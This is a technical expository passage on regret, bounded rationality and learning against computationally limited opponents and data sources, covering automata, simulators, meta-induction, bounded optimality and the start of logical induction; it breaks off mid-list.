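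Even when the class consists of all constant actions, an equilibrium can include actions that are always a mistake. Suppose a player's opponent alternates between $x$ and $y$, and the player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Against $x$ | Against $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 |
| Action B | 0 | 10 |
| Action C | −1 | 9 |

A player who answers $x$ with A and $y$ with C averages 9.5, while the best constant action averages 5. The player therefore has no regret, even though C always earns one point less than B. Blum and Mansour rule this out with a larger set of deviations, including rules such as "whenever you were about to play C, play B instead". If all players have low regret against all such rules (low "swap regret"), average play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, and players rarely use an action that is clearly worse than another.

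### Learning to exploit a finite automaton

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret against constant actions guarantees a player nearly the value of the game, which is the most it can get against a perfect opponent. It might get much more against a weaker one. In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (1995), Freund, Kearns and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best strategy against the particular opponent it faces. Policy regret makes the same comparison when its comparison class contains all strategies.

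The usual model of a limited opponent is a finite automaton. Some automata, such as grim trigger, punish an early mistake forever, so no learner can match the best strategy from the start against every automaton. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, therefore allow a grace period, after which the learner must do as well as any strategy that made the same moves during that period. They prove that one computable strategy achieves this against every finite automaton. However, as in the heaven and hell example, a learner can meet this standard even if its early moves ruined its prospects.

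The strategy may also need a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an $n$-state automaton for the Prisoner's Dilemma that works like a combination lock. It defects until the learner has played a secret sequence of $n-1$ moves, and then cooperates for as long as the learner defects. Until then, the learner sees only defection, which gives no hint about the sequence. With 21 states, some sequence keeps the learner at one point per round or less for the first million rounds, although a player who knew the sequence would soon earn five per round.

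#### Why Matching Pennies is easier

In Matching Pennies, the learner can win every round if it predicts the opponent's move, so the opponent has no way to reward or punish it. Fortnow and Whang give a polynomial-time strategy that wins every round against any finite automaton after a polynomial number of rounds. It repeats these steps:

1. It plays a fixed test sequence and uses the opponent's replies as a label for the state the automaton is now in.
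2. It plays the list of winning moves it has stored for this label.
3. If all of them win, it tries one more move and adds the one that wins, or would have won, to the list.
4. If one of them loses, two different states must share the label. It adds the list to the end of the test sequence, which now distinguishes those states, then erases all lists and starts again.

For an automaton with $n$ states, step 4 can happen at most $n(n-1)/2$ times, because each time the test sequence separates at least one more pair of states. With ten states, that is 45 times. Once a list reaches $n^2 + 3n$ moves, or 130 for ten states, the automaton must be in a cycle, and the learner can find the cycle and repeat its own part forever. If the learner doesn't know $n$, it starts with a small guess and doubles it whenever the automaton does something the guess rules out.

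#### Opponents that require planning

Freund and colleagues study a game called "contract", in which the learner earns a point only if both players sign. Predicting the opponent is not enough, because the learner earns nothing when the opponent refuses. Suppose the opponent signs only if, in one of the last three rounds, it signed and the learner did not. Freund and colleagues call such a round a sacrifice. If the learner always signs, any past sacrifice is soon more than three rounds old, and the opponent never signs again. The best plan is to sacrifice every third round, which earns 2/3 of a point per round. Freund and colleagues give an efficient learner for opponents of this type, which look for a sacrifice at certain unknown distances in the past. It earns at least half the best possible payoff.

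They also give an efficient learner for any game against automata that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The learner needs its random moves to visit every state within a polynomial number of rounds, which excludes combination locks. It builds an approximate model of the automaton and plays the best cycle against that model.

If the automaton's transitions between states are random too, finding a good strategy against it can be infeasible, even if the automaton is simple to describe and the player has the complete description. Freund and colleagues prove that approximating the best payoff is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

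#### Polynomial-time opponents

Opponents that can run any polynomial-time program are much stronger than finite automata. In Matching Pennies, a learner can still beat every deterministic opponent of this kind in the long run. It assumes that the opponent uses the first strategy in a list of all polynomial-time strategies, and moves to the next whenever it loses. The number of losses is less than the opponent's position in the list, but that position may be extremely large. The learner also needs more than polynomial time, since otherwise an opponent could simulate it and always choose the opposite, as in the diagonal argument. An efficient learner also cannot expect to predict every efficient opponent, because the opponent's moves may be pseudorandom.

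In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time opponent that punishes a learner for following any deterministic program. The opponent divides the game into phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones together. In each phase, it runs a certain program for a certain number of steps to check whether that program would have chosen the learner's action in a particular earlier round. If so, the opponent defects for the whole phase.

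Whatever program the learner follows, the opponent tests it with the right number of steps infinitely often. Each time, the learner earns at most one point per round for about half the game so far, so with the payoffs used here its average falls to about 3 or less. A strategy that always avoids the tested program's choice averages 5, but no program can follow it, because it requires knowing which programs halt. The opponent needs only polynomial time, because it checks old rounds with small step limits.

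### Data from a process with limited computation

Natural processes usually have no interest in the learner's mistakes. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, ask what a learner can achieve if an efficient program could have generated its data. They keep the yes-or-no predictions of the earlier chapters on thresholds and dimension but change how the instances and labels arise:

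- Before the game, nature draws the whole sequence of instances $X_1, \dots, X_T$ from a distribution $P^*$. The instances can depend on each other in any way.
- The label of each instance is $f^*(X_t)$, where nature fixes the function $f^*$ before drawing the instances.
- The function $f^*$ belongs to a class of VC dimension $d$. The learner knows the class but not the function.

A single algorithm provably has sublinear regret against every process that a program can sample within a given polynomial time limit. Learnability in this setting depends on the VC dimension instead of the Littlestone dimension, so thresholds are learnable.

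#### Learning with a known simulator

The proof starts with an easier case, where the learner has a simulator, a program that draws complete sequences from a distribution $P$. If $P = P^*$, the learner proceeds as follows.

1. It draws $N$ sequences from the simulator and picks one instance at random from each. This gives $N$ independent instances.
2. It lists every way that functions in the class can label these instances. There are at most about $N^d$ ways.
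3. For each labelling, it trains an ordinary learner for independent data, which produces one prediction rule.
4. It plays the real game with exponential weights, using these rules as experts.

One of the labellings matches $f^*$. The rule trained on that labelling disagrees with $f^*$ on a fraction of about $d/N$ of the instances in a typical simulated sequence, so it makes about $dT/N$ errors in the real game.

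For thresholds with $N = T = 10{,}000$, there are 10,001 labellings. The right rule can be the one that predicts 1 at and above the lowest sampled instance with label 1, which makes fewer than one error on average. Exponential weights with $\eta = 1$ then makes at most about 16 errors on average, whereas the bisecting adversary forces 5,000. Samples of what the instances might be are nearly as useful as knowing all the instances in advance, which would let the learner list their labellings directly.

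#### When the simulator is only approximate

Suppose now that $P$ differs from $P^*$. Voitovych and colleagues measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P^*}\left[\log_2 \frac{P^*(X)}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $X$ is a whole sequence. It is the average number of extra bits needed to store a sequence from $P^*$ with a code designed for $P$, and it is zero if the distributions are equal. The learner's expected regret is at most of the order of

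$$d \log T + \frac{dT}{N} + d \cdot \mathrm{KL} + \frac{T}{\log(1 + N/T)}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first two terms are the same as for an exact simulator. The third arises because the learner needs more samples, and therefore more experts, to cover sequences that are rarer in the simulator than in reality. Because their rarity is unknown, the learner builds several pools of experts from samples of different sizes and gives each pool equal starting weight.

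The last term shrinks very slowly as the number of samples grows. For a divergence of one bit and a thousand rounds, ignoring constants, a billion samples reduce it to about 50, and $10^{15}$ samples reduce it to 25. No learner can avoid this slow rate for all classes. For example, the real process might follow a certain path 5% of the time while the simulator follows it once in a million draws. The divergence is only about one bit, but a learner with fewer than a million samples will probably never see the path.

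The divergence also limits how many errors a hidden path can cause. Suppose nature fixes a threshold and a process that shows the $D$ successive midpoints closing in on it, followed by one repeated instance. A simulator that chooses left or right by flipping coins produces this path with probability $2^{-D}$, so the divergence is $D$ bits. Even a learner who knows the simulator perfectly makes $D/2$ errors on average, since each new midpoint reveals only the previous label. To keep forcing errors, nature needs a process that contains more and more information about the labels, and a short program cannot contain much.

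#### The universal simulator

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a process, $K^p(P^*)$, makes this precise. For a time limit $p$, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes any number $t$ and a supply of random bits and, within $p(t)$ steps, outputs the first $t$ instances with the right probabilities. A process that repeats one instance forever has low complexity, while one that follows a path with thousands of arbitrary turns has high complexity.

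A learner that knows only the time limit can use a universal simulator, which draws a sequence of $T$ instances as follows.

1. It picks a program length $n$, with probability proportional to $1/n^2$.
2. It flips $n$ coins to choose the program and $p(T)$ more to supply its random bits.
3. It runs the program for $p(T)$ steps. If the output is a valid sequence of $T$ instances, it returns that sequence, and otherwise it returns a default.

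Half the time, the simulator instead returns a sequence from a fixed uniform distribution, to cover processes whose shortest program is too long for step 1. If the shortest program for $P^*$ has $K$ bits, the simulator picks it with probability of order $1/(K^2 2^K)$. Every sequence is then at most about $K^2 2^K$ times rarer in the simulator than in the real process, so the divergence is at most $K + 2\log_2 K$ plus a constant. This resembles the prior weight $2^{-\text{length}}$ for experts that are programs, but here the programs generate instances rather than predictions.

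With $T$ samples from this simulator, the learner's regret is at most of the order of

$$d \log T + d\,K^2\,2^K.$$

For a fixed process, the second term doesn't grow with $T$, so regret per round goes to zero. The running time is polynomial in $T^d$ and $p(T)$ if the learner has a subroutine that, given any labelled data, finds a function in the class that fits the data or reports that none exists.

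The diagonal argument doesn't contradict this result, because the labels that defeat a given learner don't have to come from any function in the class. The learner also has to predict only the labels, not the instances, which may be pseudorandom.

The bound is useful only for extremely simple processes. For thresholds, ignoring constants, the second term is about 102,000 for a 10-bit process and about $10^{156}$ for a 500-bit one. It is this large because the simulator hardly ever picks the right program. If the learner could draw a number of samples exponential in $T$, regret would fall to the order of $d \log T + dK$, or about 520 for a 500-bit process over a million rounds, but no computer could draw that many. Limiting nature's computation therefore makes low regret possible in principle, but the known algorithms need either an enormous number of rounds or an enormous amount of computation.

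#### Assumptions the result depends on

Limiting nature's computing time is not enough by itself. A very short program can play the bisecting adversary, which flips a coin for each label and uses the result to choose the next midpoint. Knowing the exact distribution of the midpoints doesn't help the learner predict the flips. Nature must therefore also fix the labelling function before it draws the instances.

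The labelling function must also belong to the class, at least if the learner can only sample whole sequences. For a learner that draws $N$ samples, Voitovych and colleagues divide the line into $N$ parts, each with its own hidden threshold and a sequence of midpoints leading to it. The process picks one part at random and shows its sequence. With probability at least 1/4, none of the learner's samples come from that part, and the learner then errs in half the rounds on average. Expected regret is therefore at least $T/8$, since a single threshold fits all the labels in the chosen part. The labelling function lies outside the class because no single threshold fits the labels in every part.

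Listing all the labellings takes time exponential in the VC dimension $d$. This, too, is unavoidable with whole sequences, even if the simulator is exact. If the number of samples and the number of calls to an optimization oracle are both well below exponential in $d$, some class forces regret proportional to $T$.

#### Simulating the future from the present

A conditional simulator is more powerful. Given the instances so far, it samples a possible continuation, as a language model does for text. The table compares the two kinds of access, ignoring constants and assuming the learner has an optimization oracle.

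| Setting | Whole sequences only | Continuations of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator, $f^*$ in the class | regret $d \log T$, time exponential in $d$ | regret $\sqrt{dT}$, polynomial time |
| Approximate simulator, $f^*$ in the class | regret $d \log T + d \cdot \mathrm{KL}$, time exponential in $T$ | regret $\sqrt{dT(1 + \mathrm{KL})}$, polynomial time |
| $f^*$ outside the class | regret proportional to $T$ | regret $\sqrt{dT(1 + \mathrm{KL})}$, polynomial time |

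In each round, the learner simulates many possible futures and labels their instances by flipping coins. It then asks the oracle how well the best function in the class can fit the past, the current instance and a simulated future, once with label 0 for the current instance and once with label 1. The better the fit with label 1 compared with label 0, the more likely the learner is to predict 1. If the simulator is only approximate, simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run, so the learner divides the game into blocks and simulates only to the end of the current one.

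When whole sequences are enough, they can give lower regret. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, $d \log T$ is about 200 and $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 3,200. But with continuations, the learner needs only polynomial time and can handle labels that no function in the class fits perfectly.

The universal simulator cannot provide continuations efficiently if one-way functions exist, because it would have to work out which short programs could have produced the instances so far, which can be as hard as breaking a code. The learner can avoid this if it knows more about the process. Voitovych and colleagues give the example of a system whose next state is an unknown matrix times the current state, plus random noise. After observing some states, the learner can compute which matrices are plausible, draw one and simulate the system forwards. If the system has $n$ dimensions and the matrix doesn't make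 it grow exponentially, regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}\,(1 + \sqrt{n^3})$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the effects of early states never fade.

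## The argument that a restricted class fits a bounded agent

So far, the reason for restricting the comparison class has been mathematical, since no learner can compete with every possible sequence of actions. It also seems unfair to compare an agent with limited computation to a strategy it cannot run. The argument has four steps.

1. An agent can act only through algorithms that it can run.
2. Failing to follow a strategy is a fault only if the strategy was available to the agent.
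3. So the fair benchmark for an agent is the best strategy that it can run.
4. A learner whose regret per round vanishes against the class of all runnable strategies meets this benchmark in the long run, so this is the right standard for an agent with limited computation.

Several authors defend parts of this argument. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, reject the classical ideal of perfect rationality because no real program can meet it. They look for the best program a given machine can run. This approach fits the first three steps, but they measure programs by expected value instead of regret.

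*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) compares an agent with hypotheses that a program can compute within a time limit. In one example, the agent chooses between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π. The only advice in standard decision theory is to compute the digit and take the better option. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory under which an agent that cannot predict the digit better than chance should take the 0.6. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz comes closest to making the whole argument, in a defence of induction described below.

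### A ticket that pays on a costly bit

Repeating this choice shows what the argument implies. In each round, a seller offers the agent a ticket for 0.4. The ticket pays 1 if that round's bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The bit is a mathematical fact, such as a remote binary digit of π, that the agent would take far too long to compute. The seller has a much faster computer and reveals the bit after the round. Half of the bits are 1s.

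| Strategy | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always buy | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Compute the bit and buy if it is 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

An agent that always buys has no regret against the two constant strategies. Against a rival with unlimited computation, its regret is 0.2 per round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. According to the argument, this loss comes from the agent's limits rather than any mistake.

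For that to be right, always buying must be the best of all the strategies the agent can run. Another strategy can beat it only if it skips some tickets and fewer than 40% of the skipped bits are 1s. Guessing slightly better than chance therefore doesn't help. If a program guesses both kinds of bit correctly 55% of the time, then 45% of the bits it takes for 0s are 1s, and the agent should buy those tickets too.

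On a fixed sequence of bits, changing the comparison class shifts every agent's regret by the same amount, so it cannot change which agent did better. But the class does matter to an agent that chooses its strategy by worst-case regret. Suppose the agent buys with probability $p$. Compared with perfect computation, it loses $0.6(1-p)$ if the bit is 1 and $0.4p$ if the bit is 0. The worst-case loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, where both losses are 0.24. An agent that minimizes its worst-case regret against perfect computation therefore buys with probability 0.6 in every round, regardless of the bits it has seen, and earns about 600 over 10,000 rounds. If the class is instead the two constant strategies, an agent using exponential weights learns that buying is profitable and earns at least 941 in expectation. This advantage doesn't depend on any view about fault.

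### When the best runnable strategy is out of reach

An agent may be able to follow each of many strategies without being able to match whichever of them turns out best. By the diagonal argument, an agent whose probabilities are easy to compute cannot achieve low regret against the full class of runnable strategies. According to step 2, the agent is therefore not at fault for failing to achieve it.

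The natural reply is to compare the agent with programs that use only part of its budget. An agent with a million steps per round could run 100 programs of 9,000 steps each and have 100,000 steps left for updating their weights. The benchmark is then no longer the best strategy the agent could run. If computing the ticket's bit takes 500,000 steps, the agent could compute it in every round and earn 0.3, yet always buying may have no regret against the 100 small programs. The agent could make room for the large program by dropping 56 of the small ones. But it would have to choose the class before knowing which programs do well, and regret against that class doesn't measure how good the choice was.

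A related difficulty is that the agent can identify the best expert only in hindsight. A table of the first 10,000 bits takes 1.25 kilobytes, and looking up an entry is fast. The agent could therefore easily run a program with the right table, which would earn 0.3 per round for 10,000 rounds. So in any game of moderate length, the best strategy the agent can run earns as much as the best strategy with unlimited computation, and the benchmark in step 3 doesn't excuse the shortfall of 2,000. The agent's excuse is that it cannot tell in advance which of the $2^{10{,}000}$ possible tables is right.

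The best reply is that regret bounds already allow for this kind of ignorance. The allowance grows with the size of the class, and for the class of all tables it is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. This answers the objection, but it replaces the original reason for restricting the class. The class now has to be small enough for the agent to find the best expert in time, and a limit on running time doesn't ensure that. Step 2 would need a stricter sense of "available", in which the agent must be able to recognize a good strategy as well as run it.

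### Classes that are too small

A small class brings the opposite danger. If it contains only "never buy", an agent that never buys has no regret and earns nothing. The problem can also be harder to notice. Suppose the bit is easy to compute in every fifth round. The agent could average 0.14 per round by computing those bits and buying all other tickets. If it always buys, it averages 0.1 but still has no regret against the constant strategies, so its regret doesn't show that the class is missing a better expert.

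As experts are added, the regret bound grows only with $\sqrt{\ln N}$. The required computation grows faster, and somebody has to think of the experts first. Schurz accepts this limitation in his own theory. He recommends combining the available prediction methods according to their past success while looking for better ones.

### Schurz's defence of induction

Induction means projecting observed patterns into the future. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that its past success cannot justify it, because the step from past to future success is itself inductive. In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach replied that induction need not be reliable as long as it is optimal, meaning that it succeeds if any method does. His inductive rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event from the frequency so far. Sterkenburg (2018), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, explains that this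 argument fails because some predictable sequences have no long-run frequency, and another method, perhaps even a clairvoyant's, might predict them perfectly.

Schurz applies induction to methods instead of events, which he calls meta-induction. His defence has two parts:

- **A proof.** The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of all accessible methods' predictions, with weights that depend on past success. Exponential weights is one way to do this. On any sequence of events, the result is nearly as good as the best accessible method. For five methods and 10,000 predictions, the average loss is at most 0.9 percentage points higher.
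- **An observation.** So far, scientific methods have predicted better than rivals such as astrology, so meta-induction currently favours science.

The proof assumes nothing about nature, so the defence isn't circular. The defence also covers the case of a clairvoyant because, as Schurz points out in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, if a superior method were accessible, meta-inductivists would base their predictions on it.

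A method is accessible in Schurz's sense if the agent can obtain its predictions and its track record, whether or not the agent can run it. A national weather service's forecasts are accessible to anyone with a radio, although few listeners could run its models. A laptop could run many excellent programs that nobody has written yet, but these are not accessible. In the ticket game, if the seller's assistant published each bit before the sale, copying the assistant would be an accessible method, and an agent that kept buying every ticket would waste 0.2 per round. Accessibility seems a better criterion for judging an agent than the ability to run a method, because it includes outside help and excludes programs that the agent has no way of finding.

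Sterkenburg accepts most of the defence but argues that, at best, it justifies following science's predictions for now, because a rival might do better in future and meta-induction would then switch. Meta-induction can also favour science without following it. If science has the largest weight but many rivals together have more, the weighted average may be far from what science predicts. The defence therefore requires science to be far ahead of its rivals.

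#### Which methods may enter the pool

Meta-induction is optimal only relative to a pool of methods. Sterkenburg argues that this optimality justifies meta-induction only if the pool properly represents everything we could do. The obvious pool consists of science and the alternatives that people have proposed. Because this pool is finite, it avoids an objection by Arnold, who proved in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?* (2010) that Schurz's approach fails against infinitely many predictors. This can happen with the sequences with finitely many 1s, discussed earlier, because after any number of coin flips, one of them has predicted every flip correctly.

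But people keep proposing new methods, and a guarantee for the current pool of methods doesn't cover them. In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool.

Schurz replied in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2021) by extending the theorem to pools that grow without limit, provided the number of methods grows less than exponentially in time. The bound for a finite class gives a rough idea of why exponential growth is too fast. It limits regret per round to $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, which tends to zero if $\ln N$ grows more slowly than $T$. If there are $T^2$ methods after $T$ rounds, the bound is about 3% after 10,000 rounds and 0.4% after a million. If the number of methods doubles every round, the bound stays at 59%. Schurz also covers some infinite pools, in which the number of groups of methods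 with equivalent predictions grows more slowly than time.

New methods raise a further problem, because whoever proposes one already knows the past. After 10,000 rounds of the ticket game, anyone can propose a table that contains all the bits so far and arbitrary guesses for the rest. If the learner gave this table credit for the rounds before it was proposed, it would follow a method with no predictive ability. The learner can avoid this by treating a new method's earlier losses as equal to the learner's own, as Leshem's algorithm does, but the guarantee then covers only the rounds since the method was proposed.

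Schurz's reply shows that meta-induction can remain optimal while the pool grows at a reasonable rate, but it doesn't establish which methods an agent ought to include. A slowly growing pool may still leave out a simple method that would have worked, such as computing every fifth bit in the example above.

### Guarantees for the near future

Requiring regret per round to vanish does not restrict what an agent does now. An agent can refuse every ticket for a million rounds before starting to learn and still meet the standard. Wesley Salmon raised this problem against Reichenbach, and Sterkenburg concludes that a defence of induction needs explicit bounds for finite times.

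Such bounds can be useful soon if the class is small. Suppose the best expert earns 0.1 per round and the learner sees how every expert would have done. Exponential weights, tuned to the length of the game, guarantees a positive expected income after 35 rounds against two constant strategies and after 693 rounds against about a million programs ($2^{20}$). If the best expert is a 500-bit program with weight $2^{-500}$, the guarantee takes about 17,300 rounds. Poland and Hutter's algorithm, which learns about programs by running one at a time, needs more than $10^{35}$ rounds for the same program, even ignoring the constants and the larger term in their bound.

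One can reply that large classes are slow to learn for any learner, as the coin-flip examples showed. Oesterheld and colleagues go further and argue that there can be no theory of how best to use a fixed amount of computation, such as ten hours on a particular computer, on an arbitrary problem. They therefore require only that an agent learn to make good decisions in the limit. This explains why the standard cannot be much stronger for large classes, but it still gives little guidance to an agent that faces only a few hundred decisions.

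### Charging for computation

Under a limit, computation counts as free until the budget runs out, but in practice it takes time and energy that have other uses. Suppose the agent can compute the ticket's bit after all, but at a cost. The table compares the regret of always buying with and without this cost, measured against a class that includes the program that computes the bit.

| Cost of computing the bit | Net payoff of computing it | Regret of always buying, cost ignored | Regret of always buying, cost included |
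|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the last row, an agent that minimized regret without counting the cost would switch to computing the bit and halve its income. The remedy is to subtract each strategy's cost from its payoff. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, do this for games. If $p_i(s)$ is player $i$'s payoff when the players choose strategies $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and $c_i(s_i)$ is the cost of player $i$'s own strategy, the net payoff is

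$$p_i(s_1, \dots, s_n) - c_i(s_i).$$

When computation lowers a player's payoff, the model doesn't need a sharp line between strategies the player can run and strategies it can't. In one example, player 1 sends player 2 a large number, and player 2 wins if it finds the prime factors. If computation doesn't affect payoffs, player 2 always wins. If factoring large numbers lowers player 2's payoff enough, player 1 wins by sending a large random number, even though the set of strategies is the same.

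#### How costs change a game

Costs can also reverse an advantage. Suppose two people let computer programs play chess for a prize of \$100,000. Each can use program A, which costs \$10,000, or the stronger program B, which costs \$50,000. The table shows White's chance of winning, followed by the expected net earnings of White and Black in thousands of dollars.

| | Black uses A | Black uses B |
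|---|---|---|
| White uses A | 55% (45, 35) | 13% (3, 37) |
| White uses B | 93% (43, −3) | 51% (1, −1) |

White has the better chances whenever both use the same program. But switching from A to B adds only 38 percentage points to White's chance of winning, worth \$38,000, and B costs \$40,000 more than A. For Black, the switch adds 42 points, worth \$42,000, which is more than the extra cost. White therefore chooses A and Black chooses B, whatever the other does, and Black wins 87% of the games.

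Regret in these games is measured using net payoffs. Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that in a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same amount before costs, average play still approaches the set of equilibria if both players have vanishing regret. To prove this, they suppose that each player pays its cost to the opponent. This makes the total constant again, so the standard theorem applies. A player's choice doesn't affect what it receives from the opponent, so the gain from switching strategies is the same as in the original game, and so are regret and the equilibria.

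#### Paying for the experts

The model deducts from a player's payoff only the computation used by the strategy it plays. But a learner that consults many experts has to run them all, and the total deduction can exceed anything it might gain. If the deduction for each of 1,000 programs is 0.001 per round, running all of them takes away 1 per round, more than three times what perfect play of the ticket game would earn.

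The learner can save computation by running only one program per round, but then it sees only that program's result, so it faces a bandit problem in which each program is an action. The bounds given earlier then guarantee average regret below 0.1 only after about 1.4 million rounds, compared with 345 if the learner runs every program. Penalizing computation makes the comparison between strategies fairer but makes it harder for the learner to find the best one.

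Ben-Sasson and colleagues also assume that a strategy's cost doesn't depend on the opponent. This excludes players who rent computers by the hour, since a difficult opponent may make a program run longer. They treat chess as a choice between a few programs because the game with every possible strategy is far too large to analyse.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian avoid the separate bill for learning by evaluating the agent's entire program, including any part that learns or decides what to compute next. For a machine $M$ and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with known probabilities, let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected value of the history that results if program $l$ runs on $M$. An agent is bounded optimal if its program $l^*$ satisfies

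$$V(l^*, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

for every program $l$ that $M$ can run. Timing is part of a program's performance. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time first.

With finitely many programs, at least one is the best, so some program can always meet this standard. The standard also handles environments that react to the agent, because it scores each program on the history that program would produce. Against tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates gets credit for the cooperation it receives in return. In the heaven and hell example, if both environments are equally likely, going left and going right have the same expected value, so either is optimal and an agent that ends up in hell was merely unlucky.

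Russell and Subramanian find the optimal program for simple tasks, such as sorting each letter by postcode before the next one arrives. The program consists of decision rules, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. If each second of running time reduces the reward by $c$, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality minus $c$ times its running time. In the ticket game, buying at once has quality 0.1. If computing the bit first takes ten seconds and has quality 0.3, it is better than buying at once as long as each second reduces the reward by less than 0.02.

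When the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run several rules in turn. Suppose three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is at ten seconds, the slowest rule is best. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in those ten seconds, the slowest rule has only a 30% chance of finishing and yields an average quality of 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule yields 0.25, because the agent can act on the best recommendation it has by the deadline.

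Limits on memory can also change the best strategy in games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, players with unlimited memory always defect in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that nearly full cooperation becomes an equilibrium if the players are finite automata whose number of states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

#### Finding the optimal program

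The main weakness of bounded optimality is that it gives no method for finding the program. An 8-megabyte memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. The definition also requires probabilities for the environments, which regret bounds don't require.

Under bounded optimality, a program also scores better for containing answers that its designers may have no way to know. The digits of π are the same in every environment, so the optimal program for the ticket game would store as many of the required bits as fit into memory, up to about 67 million. Comparing an agent with the best runnable strategy raises the same problem of hindsight, but regret allows for the difficulty of finding that strategy, whereas bounded optimality makes no such allowance.

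Russell and Subramanian show that, for their simple decision rules, learning can replace some of this knowledge. A learner uses sample episodes to find a good rule for each possible running time and estimate its quality, then assembles a program from these rules. If each rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best for its running time and each estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the program's value is within $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ of the optimum. The theorem requires that the episodes come from a fixed distribution and that the type of rule can be learned from them. The program's value takes into account its running time but not the computation spent on learning.

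#### Allowing a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is a single constant $k$ such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, the program running on a machine $k$ times faster does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine.

This makes it possible to write one program for many deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on. If the deadline comes after $t$ seconds, the first program designed for at least $t$ seconds takes less than $2t$ seconds. The earlier programs together also take less than $2t$ seconds, so a machine four times as fast finishes all of these programs by the deadline.

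A faster machine would similarly help a regret-minimizing learner with a fixed list of experts. With 100 experts, a machine somewhat more than 100 times as fast can run them all and update their weights. With a million experts, the factor $k$ is enormous, and Russell and Subramanian regard their weaker standard as satisfactory only if $k$ is not enormous. If the learner competes against every program computable in time $O(g(t))$, no constant factor is enough. A learner that takes $k$ times as long as $g(t)$ still runs in time $O(g(t))$, so the class contains a program that does the opposite of whatever the learner does, and the diagonal argument applies again.

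## Logical induction and boundedly rational inductive agents

Regret and bounded optimality both compare an agent's score with that of a rival program. Logical induction and the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents (BRIAs) use different criteria, though they also consider only hypotheses that a program can compute quickly. Logical induction is about beliefs, and requires that no efficient betting strategy can earn unlimited money against the agent's probabilities. BRIA theory is about decisions, and requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects to earn.

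### Prices for mathematical claims

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A statement can never be more probable than something that follows from it, so an agent that obeys the rules of probability must be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the rules so that an agent with limited computation can follow them.

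In logical induction, an agent sets prices for logical sentences every day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain every sentence with a proof of at most $n$ characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. A trader is efficient if a program can compute the trader's strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

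Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so their shares would never pay out. A trader's holdings therefore have a value in each plausible world, which is an assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the list so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the prices if its net worth across plausible worlds never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

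If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. The trader risks a limited amount before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day afterward. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, and the theorem prover later shows that at least one of the two is true. The shares cost 5 dollars and are now worth at least 10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only for proven sentences would estimate only whether a sentence is provable. When shares are instead valued across plausible worlds, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to 1 even if neither has a proof.

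Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every such theorem prover. Its other properties follow from the traders that would profit if it lacked them:

- **Prices converge.** If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
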